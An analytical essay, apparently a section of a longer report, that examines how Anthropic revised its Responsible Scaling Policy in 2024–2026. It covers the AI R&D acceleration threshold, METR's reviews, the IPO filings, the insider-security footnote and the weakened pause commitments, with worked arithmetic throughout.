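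Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which the company presented as a minor update to that rewrite, no longer has the level for entry-level research that Anthropic had found hard to rule out in early February. The nearest equivalent is met when models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. A system could do everything expected of a new hire and still be far from replacing the whole staff, including the people who decide what to study.

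The policy's introduction gives two reasons for the rewrite as a whole: one developer can't control the total risk from AI, and Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The second is a good reason to drop a precise test, but neither explains why the threshold should be set at the level of the whole staff rather than a junior researcher.

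However, the new policy partly keeps the duty attached to the old level, under a separate threshold. This threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. A system can meet it without automating anyone's job, so the threshold addresses the sabotage danger more directly than AI R&D-4 did. Anthropic also wrote that adding earlier or more easily measured research thresholds, with lighter safeguards, "may be sensible", but it had not added any by July.

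### Why twice the pace means 81-fold

In April, Anthropic clarified that "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, and added a worked example.

Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power to train their best models, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective. The two gains multiply, so "effective" computing grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) over two. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, so effective computing must grow about 81-fold in a year. Growing 18-fold would fall well short, because that takes only about 1.3 years at the normal pace.

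More generally, if effective computing normally grows by a factor of *b* a year and actually grows by a factor of *g*, the pace relative to normal is

log *g* / log *b*.

Doubling researchers' productivity has a smaller effect for two reasons. The first is that researchers mainly improve algorithms, while the growth of training computing depends on money and chips. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. With computing still growing 3-fold, the total improvement would be 27-fold, or 1.5 times the normal pace. To double the overall pace and reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their normal pace.

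The other reason is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental computing matter equally. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of the labour. Twice the labour gives only 1.41 times the algorithmic pace, and the policy's 9-fold year becomes

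3 × 3^1.41 ≈ 14-fold,

which is about 1.2 times the normal pace. Tripling the algorithmic pace would take nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. These figures depend heavily on the assumed split between labour and computing, but under any plausible split a doubling of progress needs much more than a doubling of productivity.

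The choice between the two readings may have affected the verdict. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, calculated that if the code was as good as before, researchers' effective output had more than doubled under every model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But if Kwa is right, the productivity reading, which Anthropic had ruled out in April, would have put the company over the threshold by the end of June. The original phrase was about AI progress, though, so the reading Anthropic kept was the more natural one.

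Anthropic called the April edits minor on its update page, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold in the policy's change log.

### Progress that only offsets a slowdown

One substantive change in April was to the baseline for measuring progress. The February wording used a fixed period, 2018–2024. Anthropic replaced this with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", a counterfactual rate that can fall.

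Suppose a chip shortage alone would cut annual progress from 9-fold to 3-fold, but help from AI keeps it at 9-fold. A 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the April test. Outside observers would see no acceleration, because the annual rate would still be 9-fold.

In July Anthropic excluded this case. The pace must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same pace. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

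The table applies both versions of the pace test to four invented cases.

| Fastest past pace without AI's help | Pace expected now without AI's help | Actual pace | Meets April test | Meets July test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | Yes | No |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | 27-fold | Yes | No |
| 9-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | No | No |

If the pace in 2018–2024 was 9-fold, the February wording would also have excluded the second case, because one year would still bring only one year's progress at that pace. So Anthropic introduced this problem in April and removed it in July.

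But the July wording excludes more than Anthropic's reason supports. In the third case, progress is 50% faster than ever before and three times as fast as it would have been without AI. That looks a lot like the start of the process Anthropic wants to detect, but it fails the July test because the pace is not double the old record. Requiring progress to be clearly faster than the old record would have excluded the offsetting case and still counted this one.

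Even the offsetting case may be risky. If AI doubles the pace of progress during a chip shortage, progress could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold when the shortage ends, without any improvement in AI's research ability. The April wording would have given warning of this jump. The July wording still covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed, so it might give warning too, but only if the company foresees the end of the shortage.

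Anthropic also tightened a second condition in July. The April version required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but the July version requires that this seem likely. No part of the July test is easier to meet than its April equivalent.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Before the August verdict, Anthropic's February Risk Report had rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low, relying partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone,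 but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still judged the support inadequate.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in mid-August, covering the models in use on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic wrote that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It still rated the risk as low, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was less confident than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Those tests could therefore no longer measure how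 far a new model was from the threshold.

The version that Anthropic gave METR was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in it that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

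METR was right about that. In the policy's example, progress at 1.97 times the normal pace produces about 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at twice the pace, and no existing measure of AI progress can reliably distinguish the two. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold.

According to Benzinga, Anthropic's August figures compared the pace of its research with how fast it would have gone without AI, which is the comparison in the April wording. Anthropic's best estimate was a speedup of less than two times, which met neither the April nor the July wording, so on that estimate the July edit did not change the outcome. But if the true figure was slightly above two, the April wording could have produced a different result.

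### METR's split opinion

On 5 November, METR published two documents based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small team examined training data, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not ask to use the unreleased models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

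The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered the situation three months later. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The published part of the evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Brinsa and Lorica, 2026) reports the main estimates.

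| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index, main analysis | about 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Staff's informal estimates of their own speed | about 12 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects the overall uncertainty. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look bigger. The July wording sets the baseline as the fastest sustained pace of the past, so a comparison with a slow period would overstate the speed-up. The staff's 12-fold estimate came from informal emoji polls and is weak evidence, but it is consistent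 with Cotra's argument that researchers must speed up far more than progress does.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but judged that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI has then sped up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. On a literal reading, METR's central estimates therefore fail both the April and July tests.

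Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material, nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In her summary of the rule, progress must have doubled relative to the past record, and AI must be a plausible cause of the doubling. She leaves out the comparison with the progress expected without AI. Her version may be close to what Anthropic intended, because the policy requires only that the doubling be "substantially" attributable to automation. If the doubling were measured against progress without AI, AI would account for all of it, and this requirement would be redundant. The two conditions make more sense together if "the rate we'd expect" means a forecast from past trends. Anthropic has rewritten this passage twice in 2026 without clarifying whether it does.

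Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since the best evidence that research has sped up would probably also show how to speed it up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the RSP, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where redactions mattered, but noted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

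News coverage omitted some of the uncertainty. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without limiting the finding to well-specified tasks.

### Three filings and a system card

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner compared the passages on automated research.

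- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

The policy allows Anthropic to reach this verdict from forecasts, before its current models show a doubling. This makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, so they show faster progress only after the faster research has taken place. A company that waited for them would be responding months late.

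The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks, is dated 9 November. Anthropic wrote in it that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to able to replace the research staff. As Zinner observes, the system card and the filing are compatible, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Still, the sentence that Anthropic removed from the filing seems to have remained true of its newest released model.

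The forecasts behind the determination are much harder to assess than its wording. Anthropic did not name the future models it meant or say how much acceleration it expected from them. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not discuss publicly. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only those pages would have missed the determination.

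Some evidence suggests that the estimates themselves were rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces them from at least 1.5 times in a system card about six weeks earlier, to about 1.7 in a later one, to METR's 1.9 once recent internal models were included. A company simply following its data could have reached the same determination in November. But 1.9 is still under two, so the determination also depended on Anthropic expecting the rise to continue.

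### What the determination set off

For a developer that meets this threshold, Anthropic recommends security that could withstand attacks by leading states, along with strong arguments that neither insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe. Its own, less demanding plan has five parts:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for problems;
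- systematic checks of whether its models have developed harmful tendencies;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do;
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the security projects. In the November filing, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow.

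The determination may not have triggered the policy's firmest procedural requirement, a full outside review. Anthropic must get that review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold, but it did not conclude that Mythos 5.2 had. On a strict reading, Anthropic could be over the threshold without having a highly capable model.

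A separate commitment fits a verdict based on forecasts better because it covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". It could require Anthropic to delay development until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained. But it applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, and Anthropic decides whether it has that evidence.

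### A higher bar or a repaired one

The timing of the changes gives some reason to suspect that Anthropic revised the threshold to avoid reaching it. Anthropic dropped the entry-level test two weeks after writing that meeting it was becoming hard to rule out. It excluded the productivity reading in April, when its engineers' output was rising fast, and tightened the pace test a week before it next had to assess itself. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to the threshold and also approve the Risk Reports that apply it, although the board must approve policy changes too.

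The July edit is the easiest to defend as an honest repair. Anthropic explained which case it wanted to exclude and why, and the reason doesn't depend on how any particular model had scored. The edit also reversed a loosening that the company had introduced three months earlier. If Anthropic wanted to avoid declaring the threshold met, the edit delayed the declaration by about four months at most. It also kept the words "observe or expect", which later allowed the company to declare the threshold met before benchmarks showed a doubling. Anthropic could easily have waited longer, because its newest released model had not met the threshold and most researchers who had looked at the July evidence leaned toward thinking it had not been crossed.

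That declaration is weaker evidence of good faith than it would have been under the 2023 policy, because meeting the threshold now mostly commits Anthropic to plans it has already started. It is also more informative about the July wording than about the February rewrite, because it concerns the pace of progress rather than the abilities of a junior researcher.

The July change was probably a sincere attempt to fix a bad definition, though it went further than the stated reason justified. The February change is harder to excuse. Anthropic had good reasons to move the sabotage risk to its own threshold, but they don't explain why it stopped asking whether its models could do an entry-level researcher's job just as the answer was becoming uncertain. The simplest way to show whether the rewrite delayed a threshold crossing would be for Anthropic to publish a verdict on Mythos 5.2 under the old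 AI R&D-4 wording.

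## Anthropic's changes to what its thresholds require

Anthropic removed its entry-level research test but has barely changed its main weapons threshold. In October 2024, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main change by July 2026 was that it no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, Anthropic changed how it tests for dangerous abilities, which thieves its security must stop, and what it must do if safeguards aren't ready.

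The table lists the main changes to the RSP, including some that concern other thresholds.

| Date | Change | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "ASL" now refers only to safeguards, not to models | To match safeguards to particular abilities |
| October 2024 | A case that the model is safe replaces preset tests | Preset tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | No fixed 6-fold safety buffer | Evaluations can't support such precise predictions |
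| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds don't fall naturally into levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier to come through jailbreaks |
| February 2026 | Company plans separated from recommendations for the industry | One company can't keep the overall risk low |
| May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat more closely |

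### Tests without a fixed margin

Before October 2024, "ASL-3" referred to a class of models as well as a set of safeguards. Anthropic then limited the term to safeguards and listed dangerous abilities separately, which let the company require different protections for different dangers. For example, models that reached the weapons threshold needed ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft, while those that reached the research threshold needed it only against theft.

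The loss of the safety buffer probably mattered more. Under the first policy, Anthropic tested a model after every 4-fold increase in effective compute. The tests were supposed to leave a 6-fold buffer, so a model just under the warning level would need 6 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. By the next test it might have 4 times as much, leaving a 1.5-fold margin (6 / 4).

Anthropic kept the 4-fold interval but replaced the buffer with informal forecasts, because it couldn't say with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. That uncertainty is a good reason not to claim a 6-fold margin, but a weaker reason to stop requiring any particular margin, since engineers who can't predict a load precisely usually build in a larger margin. Under the later wording, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training of a model just below the threshold, but didn't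 have to.

On the day it dropped the buffer, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish it. This was one of four missed requirements in its review of the policy's first year. Two others were the late evaluations and replaced tasks described earlier. The fourth was that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions can make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task on 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

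1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. It responded to the late evaluations and the missing buffer by loosening the requirement, and to the replaced tasks by removing an ambiguity. It promised closer tracking only for the omitted techniques. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but a company that relaxes rules it has failed to meet can return to compliance without improving its practices.

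Moving away from preset tests made the policy stricter in one respect. Anthropic now had to argue that it had identified the main threats, tested for them properly, drawn out the model's full ability and allowed for improvements likely before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make that case, it had to apply the stricter safeguards, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

But the change also gave the company's executives more discretion. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether the case for a model was good enough and informed the board before going ahead.

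*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted soon after the October 2024 release, objected that this procedure amounted to little more than a decision by those two people. The critique applied the "LeCun test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. A policy passes if it would keep a company safe even with someone like LeCun in charge. The new RSP failed this test because a sceptical chief executive could accept a weak argument. The critique's author came to prefer flexible commitments, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best, but thought strong versions of such commitments would need outside auditors.

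SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the rewrite. One of its staff called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one person agreed that the policy was vaguer and that the threshold for AI research was much higher, but did not think the weapons threshold or the security standard was clearly weaker. They added that the old policy had never been very precise. Another commenter noted that the new security standard was much clearer about which attackers it covered. On this evidence, SaferAI was right about the direction of the change, but the threshold for AI research weakened more clearly than the weapons threshold or the security standard.

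The same discussion shows why preset tests were hard to defend. The critique's author had accused Anthropic of misrepresenting its ASL-3 threshold for autonomy as a warning level in a report on Claude 3 Opus. Another participant checked the documents and found that the threshold was a success rate above 50% on a broad class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, while the warning level was a score on five particular tasks. The author apologised and withdrew the accusation. But this participant also thought that five tasks made a poor warning. A model that can do 60% of such tasks has a 32% chance of completing two or fewer out of five chosen at random, so a small preset test can easily miss a model that is over the threshold.

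### The undefined next level

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, outsiders would have known what ASL-4 testing involved before an ASL-3 model existed. Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, about two months before it released its first model under ASL-3. It promised instead to review all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

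A model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, so a single scale of levels could be misleading. That is a good reason to define each threshold's tests separately, but Anthropic could still have set a deadline for defining each set. The remaining deadline required Anthropic to describe its safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached the relevant threshold, so in principle it could have published the description the day before.

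The March version also added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 but left the details of ASL-4 to a future update. According to GovAI, the company never clearly defined ASL-4 before it dropped the higher levels from the policy in February 2026.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

On 14 May 2025, days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic rewrote a footnote about which of its employees the security standard had to guard against. The change log's description of the edit is accurate but omits the most important part.

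| Source | Insiders covered | Insiders excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, March 2025 | "Most insider risk" | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state |
| Policy, May 2025 | People without access to systems that process model weights | People who have that access or can request it temporarily, and anyone compromised by a state |
| Change log, May 2025 | Not stated | "Sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |

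In the footnote, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access instead of skill. An ordinary engineer who can request temporary access to the relevant systems counts as sophisticated, while an expert hacker in another department doesn't. The standard therefore excluded the employees who could steal a model most easily. Someone who read only the log might assume the term meant a skilled spy. Anthropic called the change a minor revision on its updates page, but it also published a marked-up copy that included the definition.

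Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For the research threshold, it said the danger was the internal sabotage described earlier, which requires no theft.

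The argument about research is convincing. The one about weapons is less so, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy. A small group can also pose a substantial risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 employees can get access and each has a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

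If the true chance per person is a hundred times lower, the risk falls to about 0.2%, and Anthropic's judgement looks much better. Assessing the risk requires both the number of employees and an estimate of how likely each is to steal, and Anthropic did not give that estimate.

After May 2025, Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 standard without showing that its insider defences would stop an employee with access. The change didn't necessarily weaken its security. In its non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic had listed several defences against insiders, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and simulating insider attacks, and it may well have kept them.

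The new footnote also left open whether "insider" included staff at partner companies that run Claude on their own servers. The standard covered models on those servers. If the staff counted as insiders, those with access to the weights also fell outside the standard.

### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Until February 2026, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers, only if they gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise it had to withdraw the model or, if the missing safeguards were against theft, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable as that one until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

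The February rewrite, version 3.0, replaced this sequence with a table that lists Anthropic's own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Its own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ more for abilities its models may gain later. If its models become able to help with novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of them, but it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale. GovAI describes that level as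 protection against theft by state-level attackers.

To show how hard it would be for one company to meet the higher standards alone, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that level 5 security is "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends level 4, which is less demanding. Level 4 may also be too expensive for one company to reach quickly, though RAND's judgment about level 5 doesn't show that.

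Anthropic still promises to delay its work under some conditions that depend on its competitors. These promises mostly apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors in developing such a model, it will delay, as described earlier, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead.
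- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these conditions requires a delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race with at least one careless competitor. The second condition is especially easy to fail because every competitor must be demonstrably careful. If there are four competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all four do is about 41% (0.8⁴). Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

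Anthropic's old rules required it to add safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, but the competitor conditions don't require it to delay when it can't tell what its rivals are doing. GovAI similarly observes that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could loosen them if competitors fell short, but now starts with less strict ones and tightens them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

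In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which it had always been free to do. The addition indicates something about Anthropic's intentions but doesn't create a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

Anthropic now promises less about how safe its future models will be, but the rewrite strengthened some of its duties to explain and report. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models it uses only internally. If it decides to go ahead with a model largely because other developers' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the board consults on changes to the policy. Since late April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an external review and has had to approve the reviewers.

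### What the change log leaves out

Once the board has approved a change to the RSP, Anthropic records it in a log at the end of the policy. In 2025 Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect, but by July 2026 it promised only to do so "prior to or on" the effective date.

Anthropic's updates page has redlines (marked-up comparisons) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.1 or the two biggest rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might be almost unreadable, so a detailed change log would be especially useful for those two versions. The October 2024 entry for version 2.0 is long and gives a reason for most changes. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to a blog post.

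That post explains the overall approach well, but it doesn't mention that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds. GovAI noticed this, and also that Anthropic had removed cyber operations, which it had been monitoring without a formal threshold. GovAI suggested that Anthropic might no longer expect these risks to lead to a catastrophe. That would be a reasonable basis for the change, but readers had to guess at it.

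In the entry for May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It didn't specify in the entry whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach. Readers have to compare the two texts to find out, though Anthropic supplied a redline for this version.

The most serious omission dates from October 2024. The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The second version replaced this with a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to,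 without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

Ordinary commercial competition could trigger the new exception but could hardly have triggered the old one. The change therefore affected every safeguard in the policy. Yet Anthropic left it out of the October 2024 log entry, which it introduced as a list of the most notable changes. The new wording was public, and critics found it at once by comparing the documents, but someone who relied on the log would have missed it.

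### Whether Anthropic ever bound itself

Many readers believed Anthropic had promised to stop if it couldn't make its models safe, and the policy's wording supported that reading. In October 2024, Anthropic opened the policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In the May 2025 version, the exception that applied if competitors acted recklessly was in a footnote on page 13.

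Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argues that the policy was never an irrevocable commitment. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might lower its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic wrote in the first version that its framework "will evolve over time". Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, and quotes his description of the old promises to pause as "implied unilateral commitments".

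Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revision, but Anthropic also wrote in the first version that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level or slightly modifying its tests. A reader could therefore expect the policy to change without expecting the company to remove its central promise. The word "implied" also understates how explicit that promise was. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it couldn't meet the required safeguards.

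Anthropic also did not use the exception it had written for this problem. It relied on its general power to revise the policy, which did not require it to say that AI had become seriously dangerous. When it published the new policy, it wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. It had a case for acting early, since a rule changed calmly in advance is usually better than one changed during a crisis. But Anthropic had told outsiders what it would do if competitors behaved recklessly, and it changed that plan before the situation arose.

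Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. That is reasonable for readers who can see the evidence. Outsiders often can't, because much of it is confidential, so they have some reason to be more suspicious of changes that reduce a company's obligations. They should be less suspicious when the company publishes a reason that others can check.

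### Honest weakening and broken promises

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, at first disliked version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options for Anthropic: keep its promise and pause when necessary, at the risk of falling behind; keep the promise but use the exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its own models added little risk; or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

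This argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its word. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping the promise would be worth 10 points to the world, breaking it would cost 5 in lost trust, and openly weakening it beforehand costs 2. If *q* is the chance that Anthropic would have kept the promise, leaving it in place is better when

10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) > −2,

that is, when *q* is above 20%. A promise can therefore be worth keeping even if the company will probably break it. Williams and Freund thought an actual pause unlikely, but "unlikely" could be on either side of that line.

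The calculation assumes that a pause would be good for the world. Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone might do harm by giving less careful developers the lead. If so, Anthropic should drop the promise even if it would certainly keep it. Honesty is the deciding consideration only for people who think that a pause would be good but that Anthropic would never actually pause. Everyone else disagrees mostly about what a pause would achieve.

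A commitment can also prompt useful work before it comes due. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous content because it needed them to meet the RSP's ASL-3 standard. It hopes the public goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap will have the same effect. The goals are meant to be ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic will grade its own progress. It may be right that staff work harder towards a target they can reach than towards one that seems hopeless. But ASL-3 was also a condition for releasing a model, whereas missing a roadmap goal would mainly embarrass the company.

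The strongest point in favour of the rewrite is that severe consequences can distort a company's judgement of whether its model has crossed a threshold. If declaring a threshold crossed would force the company to stop work for years, its staff will be under great pressure to find that the model falls just short. According to GovAI, this was one of the justifications for the rewrite. Anthropic's acceptance of ASL-3 in 2025, when the safeguards were affordable, fits this account but doesn't show what it would have done if they had been ruinous. The drawback of lighter consequences is that a company may find it easy to admit crossing a threshold only because little is then required of it.

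When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it also gave up a way of raising the alarm. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that admitting unacceptable risk in a Risk Report wouldn't provoke the same reaction. Anthropic's experience with biology partly answers this argument. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but longer studies haven't clearly shown that the risk is high. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available. If Anthropic had paused because of such unclear evidence, competitors might have ignored the warning. This answer would be much weaker if the evidence became clear.

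Anthropic also had more than three options. It could have promised to pause for a limited period, such as 90 days, while it looked for better safeguards and tried to persuade competitors to join in. That promise would have been much less of a sacrifice than an open-ended halt, and easier to believe. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before the company deploys models above a certain level of capability. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise of an open-ended pause don't rule out any of these options.

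The effect on other companies is harder to judge. Eleven others had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on the RSP. Williams and Freund hope these companies will copy Anthropic's new reports and roadmaps, but worry that some will use its example to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. If that happens, Anthropic could do more harm by openly weakening its commitments than it would have done by breaking them.

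## Risk categories redefined at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

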